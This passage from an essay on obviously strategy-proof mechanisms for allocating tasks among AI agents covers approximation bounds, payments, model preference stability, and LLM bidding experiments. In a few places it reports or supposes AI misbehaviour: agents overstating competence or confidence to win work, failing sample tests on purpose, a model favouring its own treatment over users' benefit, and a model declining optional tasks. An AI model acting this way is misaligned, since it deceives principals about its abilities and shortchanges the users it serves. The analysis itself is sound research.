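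Suppose each agent needs 1, 5 or 25 minutes per job, and the principal wants a ratio better than 2. It has to ask someone a question first, say A. Any question that splits the three times must separate 5 from 25 or 5 from 1. Suppose it separates 5 from 25:

- If A needs 5 minutes and B needs 1, B must do both jobs, which takes 2 minutes. If A did even one, the makespan would be at least 5.
- If both need 25 minutes, each must do one job. If one agent did both, the makespan would double to 50.

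So A may get a job if it is slow and no job if it is faster. For a slow A to be honest, one job must pay at least 25 more than no job. For a faster A to be honest, the job must pay at most 5 more, or A would pretend to be slow. No payment meets both conditions. Separating 5 from 1 leads to a similar contradiction.

Ordinary strategy-proofness avoids the contradiction because it holds B's time fixed, and a faster A then never gets less work. The same problem can arise when choosing between two workflows. If each workflow needs two agents with private costs, a cheap agent with an expensive partner may lose the work, while an expensive agent with a cheap partner may get it. Ferraioli and colleagues prove that no OSP mechanism always picks the cheaper of two such pairs, even if each agent has only two possible costs.

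The loss grows with the number of agents, $n$, and with the number of times each agent might need per job. Ferraioli and Ventre (2023), in *On the Connection between Greedy Algorithms and Imperfect Rationality*, supply the bounds for four or more:

| What each agent privately knows | Best strategy-proof ratio | Best OSP ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One time per job, two possible values | 1 | 1 |
| One time per job, three possible values | 1 | About $\sqrt{n}$ |
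| One time per job, four possible values | 1 | At least $n/2 + 1$ |
| One time per job, five or more possible values | 1 | $n$ |
| A separate time for each job | $n$ | At least $n$ |

With 16 agents, the OSP ratios in the second, third and fourth rows are 4, at least 9, and 16. A principal can guarantee a ratio of $n$ by running one falling-price clock for all the jobs together and giving them to the fastest agent. So in the worst case, a principal that requires OSP does no better than if it had not divided the work at all.

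### OSP mechanisms as greedy algorithms

A greedy algorithm builds a solution one choice at a time and never undoes a choice. For example, to connect a set of computers as cheaply as possible, it can keep adding the cheapest link that does not create a loop. A reverse greedy algorithm starts with all the links and repeatedly removes the most expensive one that isn't needed to connect the computers. The falling-price clock is reverse greedy because it rejects the most expensive agent first.

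Ferraioli and Ventre prove that when each agent's type is a single number, OSP mechanisms are essentially greedy. The principal can approach an agent in three ways:

- It can start from the best types and give them the most work.
- It can start from the worst types and give them the least.
- It can first ask whether the agent's type is good or bad, and then work outwards from the dividing line.

A principal can use some questions to give an agent a task and others to rule the agent out, but only in special cases. Suppose an agent's cost for a task is 1, 3, 6 or 9. The principal first asks whether it is 1, in which case the agent gets the task, and then whether it is 9, in which case it doesn't. If the agent answers no both times, the others' costs decide, so an agent with a cost of 3 may miss out and one with a cost of 6 may get the task. To stop an agent with a cost of 3 from claiming a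 cost of 1, the task must pay at most 3 more than no task. To stop an agent with a cost of 6 from claiming a cost of 9, it must pay at least 6 more. No single payment meets both conditions, and paying different amounts for early and late answers doesn't help, because agents with costs of 1 or 9 would then gain by delaying.

In the scheduling problem with three possible times, Ferraioli and colleagues get within a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$ of the optimum by searching first for the slowest agents and then for the fastest. Auctions that search in only one direction can be off by a factor of $n$.

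### What ordinary honesty already costs

AI agents with different tools or training will usually be quick at different jobs, so each agent has a separate time for each job. The standard strategy-proof mechanism for this case is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which gives each job to the agent that reports the shortest time and pays that agent the second-shortest reported time. This minimises total working time, but it can make the makespan much longer than necessary. Suppose there are ten agents and ten jobs, and agent A needs 60 minutes for each job while every other agent needs 61. VCG gives all ten jobs to A, which takes 600 minutes. If each agent did one job, they would all finish within 61 minutes.

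Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen conjectured that no deterministic strategy-proof mechanism improves on VCG's worst-case ratio of $n$. Christodoulou and colleagues proved the conjecture, even for mechanisms with unlimited computing time. But *Consistency-Robustness Tradeoffs for Strategyproof Scheduling with Predictions* (2026) notes that without private information, a fast algorithm always gets within a factor of 2 of the minimum.

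OSP mechanisms are strategy-proof, so they can't guarantee an approximation ratio better than $n$ either, and the natural candidates do much worse. Suppose A needs 1 minute for a review and 100 for a translation, and B needs the reverse. A clock auction that bundles the two jobs gives both to one agent, so the makespan is 101 minutes. It would be 1 minute if each agent did the job it is faster at.

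Lotteries reduce the loss by about half. Yunpeng Li (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling*, proves that with seven or more agents, the best possible ratio is $(n+1)/2$ if honesty only has to be best on average over the principal's random draws. For example, suppose A is as fast as B at one job, as fast as C at another, and so on. One more job suits only A. The best assignment gives each agent one job, but Li's proof shows that incentives effectively force the principal to set the odds for each job from the times for that job alone. A then has an even chance of getting each shared job, so it expects to do $1 + (n-1)/2 = (n+1)/2$ jobs.

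The lower bound also covers randomised OSP mechanisms, which are random draws among deterministic ones. *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (2026) earlier proved a weaker bound of about $n/12$ for the wider class of random draws among strategy-proof mechanisms.

A principal can do better by using logs of its agents' past run times. *Consistency-Robustness Tradeoffs* studies mechanisms that weight the agents' reports by a public prediction of their times. Because the weights do not depend on the reports, honest reporting can remain a dominant strategy. The principal must balance how much it gains if the prediction is right against how much it loses if the prediction is wrong.

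### Could a confusing mechanism do better?

Given these losses, a principal might prefer a mechanism that is not OSP and accept that some agents won't know what to do. Li and Dworczak (2024) show in *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?* that this can leave the principal better off however those agents behave, as long as they avoid choices that are obviously worse than another.

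Their example, with the numbers scaled up, is a platform that arranges a trade between two traders and charges the buyer a fee of 10. Either trader can buy or sell one unit of an asset. A values it at 0 or 20, and B at 10 or 30. There is a 40 percent chance that both values are low and a 40 percent chance that both are high. In the best OSP mechanism, the platform asks A to sell at 0 and, if A refuses, asks B to sell at 10. When both values are high, both refuse and there is no trade, so the platform earns 6 on average.

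Now suppose that after two refusals, the platform asks A to sell at 20. A no longer has an obvious choice if it values the asset at 0. It can accept the first offer and gain nothing, or it can refuse, which may let it sell at 20 but may also force it to buy a worthless asset for 20. But a trade takes place whatever A does, so the platform always earns 10.

Li and Dworczak attribute such cases to the requirement that no type be confused. One rare type can force the principal to give up good assignments for all the others. This suggests a way to use Ron's posted prices more widely. If nearly every agent's cost for each task is either 3 or 7, the principal can offer 7 and accept that a few agents with other costs will be unsure what to take first.

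With a single item for sale, no confusing mechanism is guaranteed to beat the best OSP auction. But the auctioneer can gain by letting bidders jump to a higher price. Bidders that reason case by case will never jump, so the result with them is the same as without the option. Others may jump and pay more than they needed to. In the falling-price clock, A might jump down and offer to do the task for 5 when it could have been paid 6.

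The usual reply is that simple mechanisms are predictable, which Ron mentions as an advantage for planning. Predictability does not answer the platform example if the principal cares only about profit, since the profit is certain. It matters more if the principal wants to learn from the answers. When A refuses to sell at 0 in the OSP mechanism, the platform learns that A values the asset at 20. With the third question added, A's refusal may mean only that it hoped for a better price. Li and Dworczak also acknowledge that confusing rules may discourage agents from taking part.

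Jump bids look less attractive with AI agents. They earn the principal money only when agents make mistakes, and an outside owner that notices the mistakes can change its agent's instructions. A company that uses its own agents gains nothing by underpaying them in internal credits.

### What counts as payment for an AI agent

These results assume that an agent's gain is its payment minus its cost. The agent must therefore want the payment, and each extra unit must be worth the same to it. Three kinds of payment are plausible:

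- **The owner's money** fits best. The owner is then the agent in the economic sense, and the software bids on its behalf. In *IEMAS* (2026), clients and language-model agents submit bids and asks, and an auctioneer uses them to set both the assignment and the payments.
- **Compute credits** fit if the agent has other uses for them. An agent that spends 4 credits on a task and receives 6 has 2 left over. If it has no other work, or the credits expire, those 2 are worth nothing to it and it has no reason to prefer 6 to 4.
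- **A reward signal** can act as payment during training, because training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Once training is over, a promise of six points in a prompt is a payment only if the model behaves as though it wants points.

Paying agents is not enough to make them honest. In *AgentSociety* (Kesari and Kesari, 2026), agents earn payoffs that reflect their marginal contribution to completed requests. The paper proves that an agent does at least as well by passing its vote to a neighbour it believes to be more competent. But agents also report their own competence, and in the model they can misstate it when that raises their expected payoff.

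*Agora*, the system that picks agents by their reported confidence, pays them nothing, although it calls its procedure an auction. An agent's score for a piece of work is

$$b = \hat{p}^{\,\gamma} - \beta C,$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the agent's calibrated confidence and $C$ is a cost between 0 and 1 that rises with its price and slowness. A $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks the differences between high confidences, and $\beta$ sets the weight on cost. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1, agent X has a confidence of 0.9 and a cost of 0.6, and agent Y has 0.75 and 0.1. With the cost-saving setting, $\beta = 0.5$, Y wins by 0.70 to 0.60. With the default, $\beta = 0.001$, X wins easily.

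*Agora* calculates the costs from known prices and speeds, so agents report only their confidence. On 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, *Agora* scored 71.9 percent, against 68.1 percent for the stronger of its two models alone. It barely beat the stronger model on scientific programming, and *Agora* attributes this to calibration on a different kind of code.

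If the agents belonged to outside firms with private costs, the principal could replace the score with a falling-price clock for each agent. Suppose a successful result is worth 20, and X has succeeded 90 percent of the time and Y 75 percent. The principal starts by offering X 18 and Y 15, then lowers both offers by 1 at a time, asking Y first in each round. If X's cost is 9 and Y's is 4, X leaves when its offer reaches 8, and Y does the work for 5. The work goes to the agent with the larger expected surplus, 11 instead of 9, and the procedure is OSP because each agent faces only a falling price.

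The success rates must come from records, not the agents' own confidence, because otherwise an agent could raise its starting offer by sounding more certain. The clock is also OSP for only one piece of work at a time. *Agora* splits a job into several pieces, and an agent that could win more than one would face the same problem as the bidder for the wine and the violin. An agent that could take only one piece might do better to turn down a good offer and wait for a better one.

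## What AI agents' reports are about

In the falling-price clock for agents X and Y, the principal asked how little each would accept for the work, but took their success rates from records. It could have asked about both. Obvious strategy-proofness would have made only the first answer honest, because an agent's report can be about several different things:

1. **The owner's wishes.** For example, a vendor tells its agent to avoid translation work, and the agent passes this on.
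2. **Running costs**, such as the computation a task would take.
3. **The model's own leanings**, meaning the tasks it tends to choose when nobody has told it what to prefer.
4. **Ability or need**, such as how likely the agent is to succeed, or how much better it would do with database access.

OSP can protect the first three only if they are real, stable preferences over the agent's own assignment. The owner's wishes fit best because the owner lives with the result, though the model may misread its instructions. Running costs fit if the agent or its owner bears them, but they can change. In the model-routing system of Liu and colleagues, a provider's cost depends on its current load, so an honest bid may be out of date by the time the work starts. Whether models have stable leanings is an empirical question.

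An agent's need for a permission is partly a preference. If an agent gains from doing its job well, it will pick database access from a menu when that option helps it most. But its choice doesn't show whether it needs the access more than another agent does, and if it claims to need it more, that claim is as hard to trust as a claim about its ability.

### Why honesty about ability is different

Suppose an agent's type has two parts, its preferences $t$ and its ability $a$, and its utility depends on $t$ but not on $a$. Compare two types with the same preferences and different abilities, $a$ and $a'$. Write $r$ for the other agents' reports. Strategy-proofness must hold for both types, so

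$$u(f((t,a),r),t) \geq u(f((t,a'),r),t) \quad\text{and}\quad u(f((t,a'),r),t) \geq u(f((t,a),r),t).$$

The two sides must therefore be equal, so a report of ability can only move the agent between outcomes that it likes equally well. If there are no payments and the agent is never indifferent between two assignments, the report cannot affect its own assignment. The report may still affect what other agents get, but the agent has no reason either to lie or to be honest.

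Payments hardly help. If the price of a task depends on the ability an agent claims, every agent that wants the task will claim the ability with the lowest price. Keeping agents honest therefore requires the same price for every claim, so an agent's ability can affect whether it gets the task only if it values the task at exactly that price.

OSP is stricter still. If a mechanism includes a question about ability, the worst result of answering $a$ must be at least as good as the best result of answering $a'$, and the reverse must also hold. Both can be true only if every result that could follow either answer is equally good for the agent, so an OSP mechanism can include such a question only once nothing later can make the agent better or worse off.

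Suppose agents A and B both want a task, and each gains 5 from being given it, whether or not the agent succeeds. A would succeed 90 percent of the time and B 60 percent. The principal gives the task to whichever agent claims the higher chance of success, and tosses a coin if they tie. Both claim 100 percent. If B honestly claimed 60 percent, it would lose the task to A, but claiming 100 percent gives it an even chance. A is the better choice, but the principal can't learn this from anything A claims, because B would claim the same.

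Payment by results makes an agent's utility depend on its ability. If the agent that takes the task must pay 20 when it fails, A expects to pay 2 on average and gains 3 overall, while B expects to pay 8 and loses 3, so only A will accept. If the principal doesn't know what fine to set, it can start with a low one and raise it until only one agent is left. B leaves when the fine passes 12.5, and A would stay until 50.

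This rising fine is OSP only if each agent knows its chance of success and cares about the average result. Li's definition treats random draws as moves by an opponent. If failure is treated the same way, accepting a fine of 20 could leave A with a loss of 15, so the rising fine is not OSP. The fine selects agents for how much they gain from the task as well as how likely they are to succeed. An agent that gains 30 from the task and fails 40 percent of the time would stay until the fine reached 75, outlasting A.

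Rauba and colleagues use payment by results to prevent slacking. In their example, a miner finds gold two times in three when working hard and one time in three when slacking, and the employer cannot see how hard the miner works. The miner slacks on a fixed wage. A bonus of 100 per find gives the miner an expected 67 for working hard and 33 for slacking, and raises the employer's expected profit from 1,000 to about 1,433. Such a bonus rewards both ability and effort, so a principal that pays it does not learn which produced a success.

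The principal can test the agents instead of relying on their reports. For example, it could give A and B twenty sample tasks with known answers and find that A solves eighteen and B twelve. Neither agent gains by failing on purpose if both want the real task, but both gain by doing so if the task is a burden to them.

### How stable models' leanings are

There is good evidence that models' choices follow a pattern. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500 descriptions, and fitted a utility with some random noise to each outcome. The choices were surprisingly consistent with one another, more so in larger models. The pattern held when the questions were translated into seven languages, reworded, given new option labels or preceded by unrelated text. But many of the outcomes were far from everyday work, such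 as receiving a kayak, and the choices had no consequences for the models.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on whatever they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a batch of work and one twice as large, such as sorting 10 words or 20. They chose the smaller batch more often for tedious work than for creative work, and this gap grew with capability. Among models that reason before answering, the gap grew partly because more capable models chose the larger batch of creative work more often. These models seem to want fewer of some tasks and more of others, which is a problem for polarized menus, because such menus are safe only if the principal knows whether agents want more tasks or fewer.

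In their other experiments, models chose between questions to answer and between professional tasks. Models from different developers often ranked the options similarly. The median rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.79 for types of question and about 0.5 to 0.6 for industries (1 means identical rankings). So trades are likely to be scarce even among agents that are not copies of each other.

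More capable models were also less likely to choose in circles, preferring one question to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. But six of the 20 models strongly favoured either the first or the second option shown, whatever it was. For professional tasks, seven did, and without those seven the link between capability and consistency was weak and no longer statistically significant. An agent that always picks the first option has no preference that a mechanism could protect. The principal can detect this by showing the same options in a different order.

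Anthropic tested a wider range of wordings for the system card of its model Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. It gave the model pairs drawn from 3,600 tasks, most of them based on real use, asked it to complete the one it preferred, and turned the choices into a rating for each task. It then repeated the test with different framings, including one in which other agents would do the leftover tasks and one in which the question was casual and the model didn't have to do the task it chose. The ratings under most framings had correlations between 0.73 and 0.89, but asking which task would be most helpful produced ratings that had a correlation of only 0.48 with the model's preferences. A principal that asks its agents where they would be most useful will therefore get a different ranking from one that asks what they would like to do.

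In a separate test, Anthropic asked models to choose between improvements to their own treatment and good results for users. Mythos Preview's answers depended much more on who seemed to be asking than on the exact wording. Across 30 versions of each question, it departed from its own majority answer only 8 percent of the time. But when the question mentioned Anthropic's model welfare team, it put its own treatment above a small benefit to a user in at least 83 percent of cases, up from 59 percent.

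The same card includes an outside assessment by Eleos AI Research, which studied two earlier snapshots of the model. The model was largely consistent in which tasks it said it preferred, but among harmless tasks these reports only weakly predicted what it chose to do. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, but then did not choose them over concrete and simple ones. This is a reason, separate from any concern about contingent reasoning, to let agents pick tasks in turn instead of collecting their rankings, since a pick at least records what the model chooses.

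Eleos also found that the model would write upbeat corporate prose without protest when instructed to, but declined many of these tasks when told that the user didn't care whether they got done. So a leaning may show only when the principal treats the work as optional, and a company that assigns the work may never notice it. Even when a leaning does show in a model's choices, offering what the model favors may be useless as a reward. Wang and colleagues mention that Zhou and Ackerman tried to get better work out of models by appealing to their preferences, with no reliable effect.

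Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, in interviews about its circumstances, Mythos 5.1 often added the caveat that its answers might be positive only because of its training.

The strongest evidence against fixed preferences is that models choose differently when they are doing a different task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make the same choices with no context and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, where the models compared countries, changing the context significantly shifted Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 37 percent of tests. Paraphrasing did so in 10 percent, and changing the randomness of the model's sampling did so in 5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models and Llama 3.1 8B the least, so greater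 capability does not seem to make choices more stable.

In another experiment, the models chose among 50 outcomes, such as saving lives, receiving money and avoiding shutdown, in different contexts. The broad ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another were even less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest.

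These outcomes were not tasks, so the figures may not hold for tasks. If they do, the problem will be worse for auctions than for serial dictatorship. An agent choosing from a menu only needs to know its favourite, which will often be the same in every context. In an auction, it needs to know how much payment it would accept, and an agent that would do a task for 4 in one context might require nearly 10 in another.

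Some of this variation may come from a model having several rankings rather than from noise around one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that several rankings within one fixed model predict its repeated choices better than a single ranking does. If a model follows one ranking on one call and another on the next, each choice may be honest, but the choices don't reflect a single type.

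### How well models predict their own success

Even an agent with no reason to lie may be wrong about its ability. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chance of solving a task, then attempted it in a separate prompt. The main test used single-step tasks and models without hidden reasoning, since a model that reasons first could solve the task before making its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

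Most of the models did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. This can help an agent decide which of its tasks to hand back. It is less useful for comparing agents, because some may be more overconfident than others. If A claims a 95 percent success rate but succeeds 70 percent of the time, while B claims 85 percent and succeeds 80 percent of the time, a principal that believes them will choose A even though B succeeds more often.

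*Beyond Confidence* (2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks and found that models' ratings of how much effort a task would take, or of their ability to do it, predicted correct answers consistently better than their stated confidence did. The advantage was greatest for open-source models and harder tasks. But an agent with an incentive to get the task can understate the effort as easily as it can overstate its confidence.

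*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' broad ratings of their own skill, based only on a description of the task, were comparatively unreliable. Performance also varied greatly between prediction tasks on the same dataset, so even in outside testing, a good score on one task may be little evidence of skill at a closely related one.

More recent models still have the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) noted a surprising number of cases in which the model answered confidently when it was unsure.

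Payment by results does not correct an agent's sincere mistakes about its own ability. If B wrongly believes that it succeeds 90 percent of the time, it will accept the task with a fine of 20, expecting to gain 3, but will lose 3 on average. If the principal raises the fine step by step, overconfident agents are the last to drop out. A principal should therefore use tests or past results where it can, and treat an agent's estimate as one more piece of data.

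### Do changing prompts defeat VCG?

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, argues that preferences that depend on the prompt defeat VCG mechanisms, while OSP limits the damage. VCG picks the outcome $x$ with the highest total reported value and charges each agent for the loss it causes the others. Write $v_j$ for agent $j$'s value and $x_{-i}$ for the outcome VCG would pick without agent $i$. Agent $i$ pays

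$$p_i = \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x_{-i}) - \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x).$$

After paying, agent $i$ is left with the total value of $x$ to everyone, minus an amount it cannot influence. It therefore does best when VCG picks the outcome with the highest true total, which honest reporting achieves. The second-price auction is the simplest case.

Guo's first theorem is that when two or more agents have preferences that depend on their prompts, any payment scheme has some assignment of prompts under which honest reporting is not a dominant strategy for at least one agent. To prove this, Guo considers an agent that prefers one outcome under its actual prompt and another under a different prompt, and argues that the agent can gain by reporting the values it would have had under the different prompt.

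The proof fails because the VCG payment has the wrong sign. Suppose agent A values a task at −1 under its actual prompt but would value it at 10 under another prompt, and agent B values it at 9. If A reports honestly, B gets the task. If A reports 10, A gets the task and, under Guo's formula, also receives 9, for a net gain of 8. In a real VCG mechanism, A would pay 9 and end up 10 worse off.

With the sign corrected, A can never gain by lying. A's gain from lying is the true total value of the outcome the lie produces minus that of the outcome under honest reports. This can't be positive, because VCG picks the outcome with the highest total value when reports are honest. The theorem is therefore false as stated. The agent's values stay fixed throughout the proof, and VCG is strategy-proof for any fixed values, wherever they came from.

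Prompts can also cause trouble when an institution uses them to pursue its own interests. Guo describes an institution that gives the same compliance model a lenient prompt when regulators ask questions and a strict one when auditors do. The model's reports then reflect the institution's wishes, so the principal should treat the institution as the agent. VCG can work for the institution if its values are stable.

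### Does OSP limit the damage?

Guo's second theorem is about agents that can look $k$ moves ahead. It bounds the probability $\varepsilon$ that such an agent departs from honest play in an OSP mechanism of matching depth:

$$\varepsilon \leq \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2, \qquad \varepsilon_2 \leq \frac{T\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_1$ is the rate of mistakes within the agent's horizon, and $\varepsilon_2$ is the chance that a change of prompt reverses the agent's preference. $T$ is the number of decision points, $\sigma$ measures how far prompts shift the agent's values, and $\delta$ is the smallest margin by which honesty passes the OSP test. The bound on $\varepsilon_2$ uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its average. The theorem adds the two sources of error.

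Guo estimates the error rates from 500 games in GTBench, a set of strategic games for language models, with a horizon of two moves:

| Error rate | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 70B | Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes ($\varepsilon_1$) | 0.138 | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.193 |
| Prompt reversals ($\varepsilon_2$) | 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Total | 0.157 | 0.127 | 0.207 | 0.220 |
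| 95% interval for the total | 0.131–0.184 | 0.103–0.152 | 0.178–0.238 | 0.191–0.251 |

Guo rounds GPT-4's total up to 0.16 and uses it as a guarantee, but it is an estimate whose interval extends to 0.184. The estimate also comes from games that are not OSP mechanisms, and models may make more or fewer mistakes when the honest choice is obvious. All four models are now old, and Guo expects the values to change with new versions.

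The proof has larger gaps. It treats $\varepsilon_1$ as the chance of a mistake at each decision, but counts it only once no matter how many decisions there are. If mistakes are independent and occur at GPT-4's rate of 0.138, the chance of at least one mistake in ten decisions is about 77 percent.

The bound on reversals is finite only when the margin $\delta$ is positive, and in the best-known OSP mechanism, the clock auction, $\delta$ is zero. Staying in at a good price guarantees a bidder only 0, the same as leaving. Where there is a margin, Guo recommends keeping the shifts small enough that reversals stay below 0.025 over ten decisions. The measured rates for Llama and Mixtral are already above that.

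Guo also gives an algorithm for building such a mechanism, one that offers tasks to agents one at a time. One step checks that the *best* result of accepting is at least as good as the *worst* result of rejecting. This reverses the OSP test, so almost anything passes. The final check makes the comparison correctly but requires accepting to be best at every decision and under every prompt, so the principal would learn nothing from an agent's answer.

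### When a preference changes between two decisions

Guo is right to ask what happens when a prompt changes an agent's preference partway through, but Li's definition doesn't cover this case. It uses a single type $t_i$ both to evaluate the results of honesty and of departing from it, and to determine the agent's later honest moves. If the type can change, the preference used to evaluate the result may differ from the one that determines the next move.

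Suppose an AI model bidding in a clock auction values the item at 10 and agrees to a price of 6. The system then calls the model again with a different prompt, under which it values the item at 20. It honestly stays in and wins at 15. Measured by its original value of 10, it has lost 5, and it would have lost nothing by leaving at 6. Staying at 6 was therefore not obviously best. One-step simplicity doesn't help, because it relies on the bidder being able to leave at 7, and a bidder that now values the item at 20 won't leave.

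Small changes in the bidder's value do limited damage. If the value can never rise more than 2 above its original level of 10, the bidder will never agree to a price above 12, so it can lose at most 2, judged by its original value. Honesty is then within 2 of being obviously best. This argument limits the size of the loss but not its probability, and it holds even though the clock auction has no margin.

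In procedures without payments, passing becomes risky if an agent's ranking can change between turns. In the earlier example, agent D passed because it ranked the database first and could still choose between the browser and the GPU quota if agent F took the database. If D's ranking of those two reverses before its second turn, it may pick the one it originally ranked last. By its original ranking, D would have done better to take the other one at the start.

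Strongly OSP mechanisms avoid the problem, because an agent that moves only once doesn't have to rely on its own later choices. These mechanisms include serial dictatorship, single take-it-or-leave-it offers and polarized menus. So if agents' prompts will change during the procedure, the principal should ask each agent to choose once. Collecting values at the start and running the clock on the agents' behalf wouldn't work, because that is a sealed auction, which isn't OSP.

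An outside owner can also put its limit into ordinary code, so that the program leaves the auction when the price passes 10 even if the model would now keep bidding. The owner's value hasn't changed, so the clock auction is still OSP for the owner. Inside a single system, the principal can copy an agent's first stated limit into each later prompt. This helps if the agent's value changed because it had lost the earlier context, but the agent can still ignore the limit.

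No mechanism can deal with a preference that changes after the assignment. An agent may choose code reviews because the menu described them as hunting for bugs, then like them less once it has seen the code. Its choice was still honest at the time. A company that writes its agents' prompts could fix their preferences in those prompts, but then the agents' reports would only repeat what the company had written.

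## Experiments on whether language models choose honestly

An experimenter can write a preference into a model's prompt and check whether the model acts on it, regardless of any preferences the model already has. If the prompt says that an item is worth 34 dollars to the model, a bid of 34 dollars is honest and any other bid is a mistake. Such experiments can show whether a model finds the honest choice when told its preference, and whether some formats make that choice easier to find, but not whether models have stable preferences.

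### The human benchmark

Li compared three pairs of mechanisms in the laboratory. The mechanisms in each pair followed the same assignment rule, but only one was OSP. In one pair, which used random priority, people either picked in turn or submitted rankings. In all three pairs, people played the dominant strategy significantly more often in the OSP version, and the difference persisted after five rounds of each mechanism with feedback. Kagel, Harstad and Levin had already found a large gap of the same kind between ascending and sealed auctions in 1987.

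These gaps could have causes other than OSP, because the formats also differ in other ways. In an ordinary clock auction, bidders watch the price rise, learn when rivals drop out, and make many small decisions instead of one large one. Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated these features in *Obviousness Around the Clock* (2022). According to the summary in *Engineering Simplicity*, seeing the clock and learning when rivals drop out both improved people's bidding, but deciding step by step had no significant additional effect.

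The clock auction is OSP because bidders decide step by step. If they hand in their maximums beforehand and the clock only processes them, it is a sealed auction. Much of the clock's benefit for people therefore seems to come from features that OSP does not require.

### Sealed bids and clocks with language models

*Engineering Simplicity* repeated the comparison with four older models. The researchers chose models that could follow the rules but still made enough mistakes to leave room for improvement. Each auction had three bidders, and the researchers drew each bidder's value at random from 0 to 49 dollars. The sealed version was a second-price auction. In the clock version, the price rose by 50 cents at a time, and bidders did not learn when others left.

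The table gives the average difference between bid and value, in dollars:

| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

All four models bid too low on average in the sealed auction, whereas people tend to bid too high. Bidding too low is also costly. If a model values the item at 34 and bids 28 while the best rival bids 31, it misses a gain of 3. Some sealed bids were 10 to 20 dollars away from the bidder's value, but the clock auction eliminated most of these large errors.

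This clock auction didn't show bidders when rivals dropped out, so the improvement can't have come from that information, which was one of the two features that helped people. It may have come from seeing the price rise or from answering a yes-or-no question instead of naming a number, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects from OSP. A clock auction also ends before the winner shows how high it would have gone, so some overbidding can go unseen, although no bidder in the records stayed in past its value.

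### Rankings and yes-or-no questions

The same four models also played students in a school match run by deferred acceptance. There were four students and four schools with one place each, and the schools' priority lists were acyclic so that an OSP version existed. In the standard version, each student ranked all four schools. In the step-by-step version, a program asked a student with top priority at some school whether that school was its favourite among those left. If the student said yes, it got the place immediately. Otherwise, the program asked another question.

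| Model | School pairs in the wrong order in full rankings | Wrong decisions in the step-by-step version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6% | 16 of 194 (8.2%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% | 0 of 179 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 of 188 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 3 of 210 (1.4%) |

The two columns measure error in different units. A ranking of four schools contains six pairs, so a student that swaps two neighbouring schools gets one of the six pairs wrong, an error of about 17 percent. If one student in four made one such swap and the others were honest, the average error would be 4.2 percent, the same as the four models' average. In the step-by-step version, each decision is either right or wrong, so Claude's 8.2 percent is not evidence that it did worse there than with full rankings.

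Reconstructing rankings from the step-by-step answers doesn't solve the problem. A student that says yes to the first question has not ranked any pair of schools, so this method counts no errors even if the answer was false. All four models appeared perfect by this measure, and the researchers found the mistakes only when they checked each decision separately.

In 13 of its 16 wrong decisions, Claude said that a school was not its favourite when it was. The prompt told students that a school they turned down would remain available, but in fact another student could sometimes take it before the next question. A student that believed the prompt had little reason to avoid turning down its favourite, so the wording may have caused some of these mistakes.

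### Explanations that help and prompts that hurt

A principal that can't change the format can still change the explanation that goes with it. *Engineering Simplicity* tested two kinds of explanation in both the sealed auction and the full-ranking version of the match. One was a payoff tree, which set out what would happen if the agent won or lost the auction, or if a school accepted or rejected the agent. The other was a safety statement, which explained directly why honesty carries no risk. In the auction version of this statement, bidders read that their bid determines whether they win but not what they pay. In the match version, students read that "rejections only redirect, never eliminate" and that a ranking affects only the order in which schools consider them.

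Other prompts asked the models to think harder about something, such as what their rivals would do. The table shows average errors across the four models:

| Added text | Sealed bids: average distance from value | Rankings: pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.20 | 4.2% |
| Payoff tree | $1.29 | 1.7% |
| Safety statement | $1.95 | 0.2% |
| "If rejected, where would you apply next?" | Not tested | 7.8% |
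| The same, for two rejections | Not tested | 5.1% |
| "What will the others do?" | $3.93 | 5.1% |
| "What do the others think you will do?" | $3.87 | 9.1% |
| Instruction to be risk-averse | $4.71 | About 19% |

(The questions in the table are paraphrases. The baseline for bids varied slightly between comparisons, from $3.13 to $3.24.)

The safety statement nearly eliminated false rankings, but the evidence is weaker for bids. The improvements in bids from the payoff tree and the safety statement were statistically significant as planned comparisons, but fell just short of significance after correcting for all twenty prompts tested in the auction.

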